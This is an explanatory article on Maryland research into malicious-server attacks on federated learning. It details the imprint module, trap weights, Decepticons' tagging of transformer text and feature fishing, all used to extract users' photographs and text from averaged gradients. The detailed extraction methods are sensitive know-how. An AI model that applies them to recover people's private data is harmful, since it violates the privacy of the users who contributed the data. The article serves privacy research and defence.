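# The University of Maryland attacks on privacy in federated learning

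## Federated learning's privacy promise and the first attacks on gradients, to early 2021

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held by many people or institutions, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server. Google and Apple use the method for phone keyboards, and hospitals have used it to train models on patient records that stay on site. Between 2021 and 2023, a group at the University of Maryland around the computer scientist Tom Goldstein showed that a server that tampers with the model it sends out can recover users' images and text from the changes it receives, even after the changes from many people are averaged. Jonas Geiping, a lead author on that work, had published an earlier attack in 2020 while at the University of Siegen in Germany, and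 had moved to Maryland by 2021.

### One round of training

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the name "federated learning" and the basic method, which trains a model in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the users (the people, devices or institutions that hold private data) and sends them the model's current parameters. Each user runs the model on a batch of its own data and computes the gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error on that data. The users send back their results, and the server averages them to update the model for the next round.

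In the simplest update rule, FedSGD, each user sends one gradient and the server takes one step:

new parameters = old parameters − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient of user k, averaged over that user's nₖ data points, n is the number of data points across all users, and η is the step size. Under the other common rule, FedAvg, a user takes several such steps locally and sends back the resulting parameters, which the server averages. In tests by McMahan and colleagues, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication.

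A typical round of federated learning on phones involves 50 to 5,000 devices, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of Google's models for predicting the next word on a keyboard had about 1.4 million parameters and learned from 1.5 million users over five days.

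The case for privacy was that an update serves one learning task, the server can throw it away after use, and it can never contain more information than the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues expected it to "generally contain much less". Bonawitz and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the "ephemeral and focused nature" of the updates enhances privacy, but they declined to promise any specific guarantee. McMahan and colleagues also gave a counterexample in a footnote. If the model takes in a list of which words appear in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a denser model would be a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

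### Secure aggregation and the two kinds of server

If a single user's update is revealing, one remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of users' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to their update and the other subtracts. Suppose Ann's number is 5, Ben's is 7 and their mask is 40. Ann sends 45, Ben sends −33, and the server adds them to get the correct sum, 12. The real protocol masks every entry of the update and uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so that a masked update on its own looks like random noise.

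Phones often drop out of rounds, leaving masks that no longer cancel. Users therefore hold shares of one another's secrets, so a large enough group can rebuild the missing masks. A second mask keeps a user's update hidden even if the server falsely declares that user absent to remove the first.

Secure aggregation hides which user contributed what. In the typed-word example, the server still learns that someone in the group typed the word, but not who. The protocol also does not control which model the server sends to users, so it adds up their updates in the same way whether the server is honest-but-curious or malicious. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server, in the sense relevant to the Maryland work, alters the model it sends out in order to extract data.

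Another protection, local differential privacy, changes the update before it leaves the user. The user clips the update, scaling it down if it exceeds a set size, and then adds random noise. For any two possible private inputs, the probability of sending any given message must differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Anyone who receives the message, including the server, can then infer little about the input. *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2020) explains that noise added by the server protects users when the finished model is released, but protection against a malicious or compromised server requires users to add the noise themselves.

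Local noise reduces accuracy. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) cites worst-case results in which the amount of data needed grows in proportion to d/min(ε, ε²), where d is the number of dimensions of the problem. At that rate, models with millions of parameters would need a prohibitive amount of data, and developers of deployed systems have looked for compromises. For instance, *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021) describes a system that adds a relaxed form of local noise on the device.

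### Why a linear layer gives away a single input

For one common building block of neural networks, recovering the data from the gradient takes a single division. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Its i-th output is

yᵢ = Wᵢ · x + bᵢ

where Wᵢ is the i-th row of the matrix. Call the model's error L. Raising bᵢ by a small amount raises yᵢ by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is

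∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂yᵢ

Raising a weight in row i moves yᵢ in proportion to the entry of x that the weight multiplies, so the gradient for the whole row is

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂yᵢ) · x

Both gradients are in the update. Dividing the second by the first removes the unknown factor and leaves the input:

x = (∂L/∂Wᵢ) / (∂L/∂bᵢ)

Any row with a nonzero bias gradient will do. If the layer is the first in the network and x is a photograph, the server recovers the photograph exactly.

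Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, credit this observation to Yoshinori Aono and co-workers and point out its main limit, which is that it needs a batch of one. With two data points x₁ and x₂, write a₁ and a₂ for their values of ∂L/∂yᵢ. The update contains averages over both, and the same division now gives

(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is 1, the result is three quarters of the first image plus one quarter of the second. The server knows neither a₁ nor a₂, so it cannot simply separate the two images, and with 50 images the mixture is unrecognizable. But if a₂ is zero for some row, that row gives x₁ exactly, and the Maryland group's imprint module later relied on this.

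### Gradient matching

Most image classifiers do not begin with a linear layer, so attackers needed a more general method, called gradient matching. The server already has the model, having sent it to the user. It starts from an image of random noise, computes the gradient that this image would have produced, and compares the result with the gradient the user sent. It then adjusts the pixels to shrink the difference, and repeats. If only one image produces the user's gradient and the search does not get stuck, the noise turns into the user's picture.

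Wang and colleagues already did this in 2018, as one component of a larger attack. They minimised the squared distance between the two gradients, plus a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. They then fed the rough results to an image generator. In a test with ten users and a set of face photographs, they reconstructed images for the one user whose pictures showed people wearing glasses. They call their server malicious, but in the main version of their attack it only analyses the updates, which is usually called honest-but-curious.

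Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) turned the search into an attack in its own right in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They recovered small images almost pixel for pixel and, using the language model BERT, reconstructed sentences from a conference website nearly word for word after about 30 steps. They also tested Gaussian noise as a defence. Noise strong enough to stop the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, from 76.3% to 45.3%, and the images could still be recovered when the noise was weaker.

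Zhu and colleagues tested their attack under favourable conditions, though. They used networks with random weights, as they are before training. They also replaced the usual ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, with a smooth one, and removed the strides that image networks normally use to shrink a picture as it passes through. They tested batches of no more than eight.

In *iDLG*, a small follow-up, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) simplified the search by showing that the server can read a single example's label directly from the last layer's gradient. With the standard classification loss, the derivative with respect to each class score is the predicted probability of that class, minus one for the true class. Only the true class has a negative derivative, and the sign carries over to the gradient of the last layer's weights.

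### Geiping's attack at Siegen

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, tested whether gradient matching would work on realistic networks. They assumed that the server could store and study each user's updates but could not change the architecture or send false parameters.

The first was the measure of fit. A gradient has a length and a direction, and the length mostly reflects how well the model already handles the data point, so it shrinks as training goes on. The direction retains more information about the image. They therefore replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two gradients. The server looks for the image x that minimises

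1 − cos(gradient of x, gradient received) + α · TV(x)

where TV, total variation, is a smoothness penalty of the kind Wang and colleagues had already used, and α sets its weight. The second change was to the search itself. The older attacks used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature and struggles with the kinks of ReLU networks. Geiping and colleagues used Adam, the ordinary workhorse of deep learning, and gave it only the sign of each pixel's derivative.

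They measured the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how close a reconstruction is to the original. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals −10 · log₁₀ of the mean squared error. A typical pixel is off by a tenth of the full range at 20 dB and by a fifth at 14 dB. The averages below are for 100 images of 32 by 32 pixels, with the older method allowed 16 restarts.

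| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Small smooth network, untrained | 46.25 dB | 18.00 dB |
| Small smooth network, trained | 13.24 dB | 18.08 dB |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 dB | 19.83 dB |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 dB | 13.95 dB |

The older method does much better in the setting it was developed in, where its copies are close to perfect. On the trained ResNet, a standard type of deep image network, it fails completely. The new method produces recognisable pictures there, although its PSNR of 13.95 dB is far from that of a perfect copy. PSNR is a crude guide to privacy, because the reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one despite their lower score.

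The choice of optimiser seems to have mattered most. In a separate test on ten images, the full method scored 20.12 dB. Going back to L-BFGS lowered the score to 5.13 dB, and going back to squared distance lowered it to 15.13 dB. Dropping the smoothness penalty lowered it only to 19.96 dB.

The attack also worked on full-sized photographs with a trained 152-layer network, but unevenly. Two pictures of a fish came out clearly, while a picture of a black swan leaked almost nothing. Results were also uneven when the team averaged the gradients of 100 small images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, and the paper shows the five best, in which the object is still visible. Five images out of 100 would be of limited use to an attacker, but they show that averaging does not guarantee protection for any particular image in the batch, and users cannot know in advance which images will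 leak.

FedAvg offered little extra protection in their tests. For eight images processed together, the score was 16.49 dB after one local pass over the data and 16.58 dB after five. However, the tests used an untrained network, and the images within each batch all had different labels. The attack also always assumed that the labels were known. *iDLG* justifies that assumption for a single image, but much less for a batch in which several images share a class.

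In the paper's appendix, Geiping and colleagues wrote that reconstruction becomes "nearly trivial" if the server may modify the model. The server could put a linear layer at the front and use the division above, or give each example in the batch its own weights, which would expose batches of any size. Even if it left the architecture alone, it could set the convolutions, the filters that make up most of an image network, to pass the picture unchanged to the final linear layer. They did not pursue these attacks further, noting only that users would have to vet any incoming model.

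### What researchers believed in 2021

The next advance still assumed an honest server. In *See through Gradients*, Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021) ran several searches at once from different random starts and pulled them towards a consensus image. They tested the attack on photographs from the large ImageNet collection, at a batch size of 48. For about 28% of the images, the original was the closest match in the dataset to its reconstruction, which is much easier to achieve than an exact copy. The attack assumed that no two images in a batch shared a label. In the main tests, it was also given the batch normalisation statistics, the means and variances that some networks compute from each private batch.

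*Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) showed how much such assumptions matter. The researchers found that the published code for Geiping's attack also relied on those statistics. Without them, it could no longer produce a recognisable version of even a single high-resolution photograph. They concluded that users could defend against the best attacks with a minor loss of accuracy, that larger batches help, and that a batch smaller than 32 "is not safe". Their measurements give limited support for the number 32, because with labels and statistics known and no defence in place, reconstructions were on average as similar to the originals at 32 images as at 16.

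Yin and colleagues took their 28% recovery rate as proof that averaging does not make gradients safe. Others were reassured by the remaining 72% and by how fast recovery fell as batches grew. In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) write that the field then saw aggregation as "the main source of security in federated learning". On that view, a user with a moderately large batch, in a round with many other users, had little to fear. Later attacks undermined this belief, first through servers that alter the model and then, in 2025 and 2026, through stronger gradient inversion.

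## Robbing the Fed, 2021: a modified model that copies out user data

Fowl and colleagues targeted aggregation and assumed a stronger attacker than most earlier work had. In their attack, the server chooses the model's architecture and the parameters it sends out. It otherwise follows the protocol and does not control the software on users' devices, which correctly computes an update for any model it receives.

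A company that writes the software on a phone could have it upload the photos, so this limit makes more sense when different parties supply the software and the model. Fowl and colleagues mention services that let outside organisations train their own models on other people's devices. They cite OpenMined's *Announcing 4 New Libraries for Federated Learning on Web and Mobile Devices*, which introduced tools for training in web browsers and on Android and iOS phones. A customer of such a service would supply the model but not the code that runs it. An intruder who takes over an honest company's server or its traffic could do the same.

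### The imprint module

An attacking server can recover a data point from a linear layer's gradient if no other data point contributes to the same row. In a plain linear classifier, the labels partly separate the images, because each row of the gradient comes mostly from images of one class. Fowl and colleagues recovered 64 ImageNet photographs this way when all 64 had different labels, but 64 photographs of white sharks came out as a single blur. The server cannot choose its users' labels, and this method stops working once the classifier sits in front of a larger network. Fowl and colleagues therefore sorted the images by a quantity that the server chooses.

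Their imprint module is a linear layer with a ReLU after it, for example at the front of an image network. Every row of its weight matrix is the same. If an image consists of m numbers, each weight can be 1/m, so that every row computes the image's average brightness, h(x). Only the biases differ. Row i has the bias −cᵢ, so its output is

yᵢ = h(x) − cᵢ

and the thresholds c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on rise from row to row. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, and a row adds nothing to the gradient for an image on which its output is zero. An image therefore leaves a trace in row i only if it is brighter than cᵢ.

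Write aₜ for the derivative of the error with respect to a row's output on image t. Up to a constant that cancels later, the update contains two sums for row i, both over the images brighter than cᵢ:

weight gradient Gᵢ = Σ aₜxₜ  and  bias gradient βᵢ = Σ aₜ

Every image brighter than cᵢ₊₁ appears in row i and again in row i+1. Subtracting one row from the other removes all of these images at once, and the server computes

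(Gᵢ − Gᵢ₊₁) / (βᵢ − βᵢ₊₁)

If exactly one image has a brightness between the two thresholds, the result is that image. The cancellation works only if an image has the same aₜ in every row it activates. The server ensures this by making the next layer either average the rows' outputs or give them all the same weights, so a change in any active row has the same effect on the error.

Suppose a batch holds four images, A, B, C and D, with brightness 0.1, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.8, and the module has four rows with thresholds 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6.

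| Row | Threshold | Images in the gradient | Left after subtracting the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A, B, C, D | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | B, C, D | B and C, mixed |
| 3 | 0.4 | D | nothing |
| 4 | 0.6 | D | D (there is no next row) |

The server recovers A and D exactly. B and C fall in the same band, so the division gives only a weighted average of the two, with weights the server does not know. An extra row with a threshold of 0.32 would have separated them.

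### How many images to expect

The server picks thresholds that make an image equally likely to fall into any of the k bands. Evenly spaced thresholds would waste rows, because most photographs have medium brightness. To choose them, the server needs an estimate of how brightness varies across users' images, which is much easier to get than the images themselves. Fowl and colleagues found that 0.1% of ImageNet was enough for a close estimate.

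The share of images that come out exactly is then a problem about balls and boxes. A given image is alone in its band if the other n − 1 images all miss that band, and each misses it with probability 1 − 1/k. If the images are independent of one another, the expected number recovered is

n(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹

For 64 images and 156 bands, this gives 42.7 images, or 67%. Fowl and colleagues put the figure lower, at just over 50%. Their Proposition 1 counts the ways of distributing n images over k bands and treats every pattern of occupancy as equally likely. Their sum simplifies to a recovered share of

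k(k − 1) / ((n + k − 1)(n + k − 2))

which is 51% here, or 50% after a small correction they make for images outside all the bands.

The proposition wrongly assumes that every pattern of images across bands is equally likely. With two images and two bands, there are three patterns: both images in the lower band, both in the upper band, or one in each. The proposition gives each a probability of one third, but two independent images land in different bands half the time, just as two coin tosses give one head and one tail half the time. The proposition therefore understates how well the attack works.

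Measurements support this. In *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues (2023) ran the imprint module on 64,000 images with four rows per image and recovered 48,992 of them. The table compares this result, and two from Fowl and colleagues, with both calculations.

| Data | Rows | Equally likely patterns | Independent images | Measured |
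|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 photographs | 128 | 45% | 61% | 66% identified |
| 128 passages of text | 512 | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| 64,000 small images | 256,000 | 64% | 78% | 77% |

The largest test is the most informative because chance has little effect at that size. In the text experiment, the attack recovered 110 passages, compared with the 100 expected under independence, but chance alone typically shifts the count for a single batch by about six. The formula assumes that the images are unrelated. If a user sent 64 photographs taken at night, they would crowd into a few bands and the attack would recover fewer of them.

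### The experiments

For their main test, Fowl and colleagues put a module with 128 rows in front of a ResNet-18 and computed one gradient over 64 ImageNet photographs. They counted a photograph as identified if its reconstruction was closer, pixel by pixel, to the original than to any other image of the same class in ImageNet's validation set. They identified 42 of the 64 (65.6%). Geiping's 2020 attack, run on the same batch with an unmodified network, identified four (6.25%).

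They also ran the 2020 attack on the modified network, and it largely failed to reveal the weakness that simple subtraction exposes. A user who vetted incoming models by running known gradient-matching attacks would not have noticed the problem.

The paper's headline score, a mean PSNR of 75.75 dB, should be read with care because Fowl and colleagues averaged the PSNRs of individual images, which they acknowledge favours successes. A failed reconstruction cannot score below zero, while a perfect one is limited only by the computer's rounding error. If half the images score 140 dB and the other half 12 dB, the mean is 76 dB, although no image scores close to that. Averaging the squared errors first gives 0.0183, which corresponds to a PSNR of 17.4 dB. Most of the pictures were near-perfect copies and the rest were failures, so the number of images identified is the better summary.

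The main test assumed that brightness follows a normal distribution, which is only roughly true. Using a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, raised the share of images identified to 71.9%. Sorting by the strength of a particular wave pattern in the image, rather than by brightness, raised it to 79.7%. Sorting by a random weighting of the pixels reached 75% and requires no knowledge of what images look like.

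The same random weighting works on text. Fowl and colleagues inserted a module with 512 rows into a transformer, the standard type of language model, just after the layer that turns words into lists of numbers. They perfectly recovered 110 of 128 passages, each 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, from one gradient computed over all of them. Unlike gradient matching, the imprint module does not need the smoothness of photographs, which text lacks.

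#### One image from thousands

An attacker who needs only one image can do without most of the rows. In what Fowl and colleagues call the one-shot attack, the server sets up a single narrow band that each image has a 1-in-n chance of hitting. They write that, with the best choice of band, a data point leaks on average once every four batches, however large the batch. That figure again comes from treating all patterns as equally likely. For independent images, the chance that exactly one lands in the band is

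n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. The attack succeeds in more than one batch in three.

"Robbing the Fed" demonstrates the attack on a gradient averaged over 16,384 ImageNet photographs, equivalent to 256 users contributing 64 images each. The recovered image, of a minibus, had a PSNR of 161 dB, meaning it matched the original except for rounding error. The licence plate was legible, and the researchers blanked it out for publication.

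#### Several local steps

Under FedAvg, users change the model's weights several times before they report back, so neighbouring rows no longer cancel cleanly when the server subtracts them. Fowl and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU with a function that is flat below 0 and above 1, and scaled each row so that only images inside its band fall on the slope between. Images outside the band add nothing to that row, so the server can skip the subtraction. They identified 70.3% of 64 photographs spread over eight local steps. The copies were less exact than before, and a few pictures appeared twice because the bands shifted during training.

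This version scales badly. Each row's weights are divided by the width of its band, so more rows mean narrower bands and larger weights. Eventually the user's small changes to those weights are lost to rounding. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *LOKI*, with users who each took eight local steps on small images. The share of images recovered fell to 7.6% with 15 users and to 0.95% with 30. The 2021 attack therefore mostly failed against FedAvg combined with secure aggregation over many users. Their own attack, also called *LOKI*, changes the model further to get around the problem.

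### How minimal is the modification?

Fowl and colleagues describe their changes to the model as minimal, and they propose to measure a modification by the number of parameters it adds. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and each row of the module needs one weight for each. The 128 rows of the main experiment therefore add

128 × 150,528 = 19,267,584 weights

to a ResNet-18 that has about 11.7 million parameters. That is an increase of 165%. If the server uses a second linear layer to turn the module's output back into the shape of an image, the increase doubles to 330%. It can avoid this second cost by adding the sum of the outputs to the next layer.

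The word fits the one-shot attack much better. Fowl and colleagues say the attack adds 1% to the parameters of a ResNet-18, but they also say it needs twice as many parameters as there are numbers in the image, which would add 2.6%. A single row would add 1.3%, and is enough if the server uses the very brightest images as its band, because there are then no brighter images to subtract.

The module also needs fewer parameters if the server places it deeper in the network, where rows are shorter, and sets the earlier layers to pass the picture through. In the simple version that Fowl and colleagues tested, the picture shrinks to 28 by 28 pixels before the third block of a ResNet-18 and to 7 by 7 before the final pooling step.

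Recovering images in bulk from many users makes the model impractically large. Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues calculated that four rows per image, for 1,000 users with 64 images each, would add 6 GB to the model even if the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. By comparison, a ResNet-18 takes up 45 MB. At 256 by 256 pixels, the addition would be about 375 GB. They cut the 6 GB to 18 MB by giving each user a separate portion of the layer and setting the rest to zero, which reduces download size, storage and computing time. The upload shrinks much less, to about 3 GB per user, because secure aggregation masks the zeros too.

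"Minimal" is a fair description of the one-shot attack, but not of the experiment with 64 photographs. It also fits attacks on any model that already has a large linear layer in the right place, because the server then only needs to change the parameters.

### What is left of secure aggregation

Secure aggregation does not stop the imprint module under FedSGD, because the module works on a sum of gradients and the protocol gives the server that sum. Ten users with 100 images each produce the same sum as one user with the same 1,000 images, so the server needs the same number of rows in both cases.

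The server still does not learn whose image it has recovered. Fowl and colleagues conclude that the attack reduces secure aggregation to secure shuffling, which Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, define as a protocol that gives the server everyone's messages in no particular order and with no link to the senders. This slightly overstates the leak, since a shuffler delivers every message and the imprint module loses the images that share a band. But anonymity does little to protect someone whose photograph shows a licence plate or whose message mentions their name. In the basic shuffling design that Kairouz and colleagues describe, users add noise to their data before it reaches the shuffler, so the privacy of the contents does not depend on shuffling alone, but users protected only by secure aggregation had added no such noise.

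Even the anonymity depends on every user getting the same model. If the server sends each user different filters, as in *LOKI*, it can place their gradients in separate parts of the sum and identify which user each image came from.

### Trap weights, a concurrent attack

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar result at about the same time with a different method. Its "trap weights" are random, half of them positive and half negative, with the negative ones slightly larger in magnitude. For most images, the weighted sum in a given row is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Occasionally a row's sum is positive for exactly one image in the batch, and dividing the row's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers that image. The server does not need thresholds or a special layer after the first.

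A user who checks for identical rows could detect the imprint module. Fowl and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that a server can randomise some entries or add rows that do ordinary work. The imprint module has a clearly higher yield than trap weights. Fowl and colleagues found this at every scale they tried, and Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues found the same for layers of equal size. Aggregation also affects trap weights more. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues found that the yield of trap weights falls as more users join the round, even when the number of rows grows in proportion.

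Both attacks need a linear layer that takes in the whole input. Some models for tabular data already have one, so the server can attack them by changing only the parameters. The linear layers of an ordinary transformer process one token at a time, so for their experiment on text, Fowl and colleagues had to add a layer that spans the entire passage. A user who inspected the architecture could see the added layer.

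## Decepticons and Fishing for User Data, 2022 to 2023: changing only the weights

A user can rule out added layers by installing software that accepts only one vetted architecture. An attacker would then have to build any imprint module into the application from the start. Two Maryland papers from 2022 present attacks that avoid this problem by changing only the parameters, which the server has to send in every round anyway.

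Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Decepticons*, assume that secure software enforces the protocol and checks that the model is a standard transformer. The server can still set the transformer's weights to any values. It can send altered weights to one group of users for a single round and honest weights the rest of the time. The next update overwrites the altered model, so nobody can find it afterwards. An intruder with brief access to the server or a single disgruntled employee could do this. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, make the same assumption for image classifiers, although one version of their attack takes several rounds. Users may or may not be able to spot the altered weights during the attack rounds.

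### Why text looked safe

A language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token of a text. A transformer usually adds a second embedding that depends on the token's position, and passes the sum through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information between the tokens of a sequence, and a feed-forward part, which passes each token separately through linear layers.

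The gradient of those linear layers is an average over every token, so for a passage of 512 tokens it resembles an average over 512 images, which no gradient-matching attack could undo. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TAG*, had applied gradient matching to transformers with an honest server, giving extra weight to differences in the early layers. They recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens in a dataset of sentences mostly 5 to 15 words long, but the attack weakened with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, later recovered text from batches of up to 128 sentences. According to *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026), both methods break down as batches grow.

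With text, unlike with images, the attacker also knows the whole vocabulary and every possible position, so even a rough copy of an embedding can be enough to identify the exact word.

### How Decepticons works

The server can get the words without any tampering. The embedding table has one row per token in the vocabulary, and in many models a row receives a gradient only if its token occurs in the data. Fowl and colleagues also recovered how often each token occurs. Some models end with one bias per token in the vocabulary, and the gradient of the bias for token v, averaged over T predictions, is

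(average predicted probability of v) − (number of times v is the correct answer) / T

An untrained model spreads its predictions over tens of thousands of tokens, so the first term is tiny. If a token is the correct answer 3 times in 100, its gradient is close to −0.03. Word counts estimated this way were more than 99% accurate. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, lacks this bias. It also uses its embedding table to make predictions, so every row has a nonzero gradient. But the rows of tokens that occur have much larger gradients, and a simple cutoff on gradient size gave 93.1% accuracy on 13,824 tokens.

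An unordered collection of words from many users reveals little about any one user. To put the words in order, the server needs the vectors that enter the first block, each of which is a token embedding plus a position embedding. It extracts them by applying the binning method of "Robbing the Fed" to the first linear layer in every feed-forward part, which the transformer already has.

A single layer has too few bins for long texts, so the server uses the rows of all the blocks as one long series of bins. To give every block practically the same input, it switches off attention after the first block and limits each feed-forward part's output to one reserved entry, with the output scaled down to almost nothing. BERT-Base has 12 blocks with 3,072 rows each, or 36,864 bins. If tokens spread over these bins evenly and independently, 97% of 1,000 tokens would be alone in their bin, or 92% of 3,200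 tokens.

The server has all the embeddings because it sent them. It compares the recovered vectors with the position embeddings and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. It then subtracts the paired position embedding from each vector and matches the remainder to the words it has already counted.

With five sequences, this yields five first words, five second words and so on, and no indication of which belong together. Attention is the only part of a transformer in which the tokens of a sequence interact, so the server uses it to tag them. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens in the sequence, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the token's vector. In the first block, the server sets

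query = γ · p₀,  key = u,  value = the first d′ entries of u

where u is the token's own vector, p₀ is the embedding of the first position and γ is a very large number. Every query is now the same and matches the first token best, so that token gets almost all the weight. As a result, every token in the sequence receives a copy of the same piece of the first token. The server sorts the recovered vectors by this tag and then orders each group separately.

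The tag depends only on the first token, so two sequences that start with the same token get the same tag. This probably happened less often in the experiments, which used passages cut from longer texts, than it would with chat messages.

### What the attack recovered

Fowl and colleagues tested a three-layer transformer with 11 million parameters, BERT-Base with 110 million, and the smallest version of GPT-2 with 124 million. Each "user" was a Wikipedia article from the Wikitext collection, and the results are averages over the first 100 articles that were long enough. A token counted as correct only if it was the right token in the right position.

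On GPT-2, the attack recovered over 90% of tokens in their exact positions from single sequences of more than 1,000 tokens. With more than 100 users and sequences of 32 tokens, it recovered almost all the words and placed over 50% of them exactly. It recovered some sentences almost perfectly even when average accuracy was much lower. Random strings were easier to recover than ordinary prose, which puts passwords at particular risk. The attacker can also check the results, because if a token was alone in its bin, its token and position embeddings together fully account for the recovered vector.

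On the smallest model with a single sequence, TAG's accuracy by the same measure dropped below 20% almost immediately as the text grew longer, and soon approached zero. Decepticons remained accurate beyond 1,000 tokens. Much of this gap arises because TAG assumes the server hasn't tampered with the model. Deng and colleagues also tested TAG mainly on tasks with two possible labels, whereas in next-word prediction every token in the vocabulary is a possible label.

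Some choices in the experiments helped the attacker. The researchers turned off dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of a network during training, and they argue that a server can usually turn it off itself. Leaving it on lowered accuracy for a 512-token sequence on GPT-2 from 93.36% to 81.25%. In the main experiments they also made a small change to the architecture, replacing GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 and BERT normally use, with ReLU. In a separate test with GELU, they enlarged the weights to make it behave more like ReLU, and the attack did about as well.

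Decepticons also needs a plain gradient, as in FedSGD. Fowl and colleagues point out that a malicious server could turn FedAvg into FedSGD by asking for a single local step. This assumes that users let the server choose the number of local steps.

#### Would it have worked on Google's keyboard?

*Decepticons* cites Google's keyboard, Gboard, as a practical example, where a user trained on about 400 sentences of four words each. The first version of the paper calls this "well within the range of the investigated attack". But *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes the keyboard model as a variant of the LSTM, an older design than the transformer that processes text one word at a time. It had neither the attention that Decepticons uses to tag sentences nor the feed-forward blocks it uses as bins. The model was still an LSTM in *Two Models are Better than One* (2022),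 which presents a separate attack on it. A later version of *Decepticons* adds the condition "if trained with a transformer model".

Even with that condition, the example is weaker than it looks. The total of about 1,600 words is within range, but many of the hundreds of four-word messages would start with the same word, and the attack would give those messages the same tag. On the other hand, the word-counting step does not depend on the transformer, because an LSTM also has an embedding table. The 2018 system offered little protection against a curious server either, because users had to trust Google not to examine their individual updates.

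### Fishing for one image

Wen and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on image classifiers of any architecture. Their attack changes only the last layer, which turns features (numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image) into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Suppose the server is after photographs of goldfish. It sets the last layer's weights to zero for every class except goldfish. Write W for the goldfish weights and p for the probability of "goldfish" that the model gives an image. The signal that flows back from the last layer into the rest of the network is then

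(p − 1) · W for a goldfish, and p · W for any other image

The server also gives all the other classes a very high bias, 1,000 in the experiments, which makes p practically zero for every image. An image of a goldfish now contributes −W, and any other image contributes almost nothing. If the batch contains only one goldfish image, the averaged gradient below the last layer is therefore that image's gradient divided by the batch size, so the server has isolated it regardless of how many other images there are.

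If there are several goldfish, the server separates them by one feature, f. It makes the goldfish score depend only on that feature:

score = β(f − θ)

where θ is a cutoff and β is large. For a goldfish with f above the cutoff, p is close to 1, the model is already right and the gradient vanishes. For a goldfish below the cutoff, p is close to 0 and the gradient is large. If exactly one goldfish is below the cutoff, its gradient is the only one left.

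This can fail when the batch contains other classes. A shark above the cutoff also gets a goldfish probability close to 1, and this serious error produces a large gradient of its own. In Remark 3.3, Wen and colleagues state that to avoid this, it is enough for one side of the cutoff to contain images of only one class, which in this example means only goldfish above the cutoff. They found that features allowing such a cutoff appear naturally in later rounds of training, especially among features with a high average value. Feature fishing in mixed batches is thus less reliable early in training, and the claim that the attack works on arbitrarily large batches depends on finding a suitable feature.

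#### Choosing the cutoff

When the users are millions of phones, the server may never encounter the same one twice, so it collects statistics from some users before attacking others. For each user in the first group, it divides the weight gradient of the goldfish row by its bias gradient, which gives the average features of that user's goldfish. From these averages, it picks a feature that roughly follows a normal distribution and estimates its mean and spread. If a batch contains m goldfish, the server sets the cutoff so that each goldfish has a 1-in-m chance of falling below it. The chance that exactly one does follows the same formula as the one-shot attack in "Robbing the Fed". That chance is 42% for four goldfish and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as m grows.

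To test this, Wen and colleagues gave each user ten ImageNet photographs, four of them from the target class, and used a trained ResNet-18. Among 100 new users, the attack isolated exactly one image in 39% of cases, close to the prediction. It captured no images in 35% and two or more in 26%. With a randomly chosen feature, the success rate was 19%.

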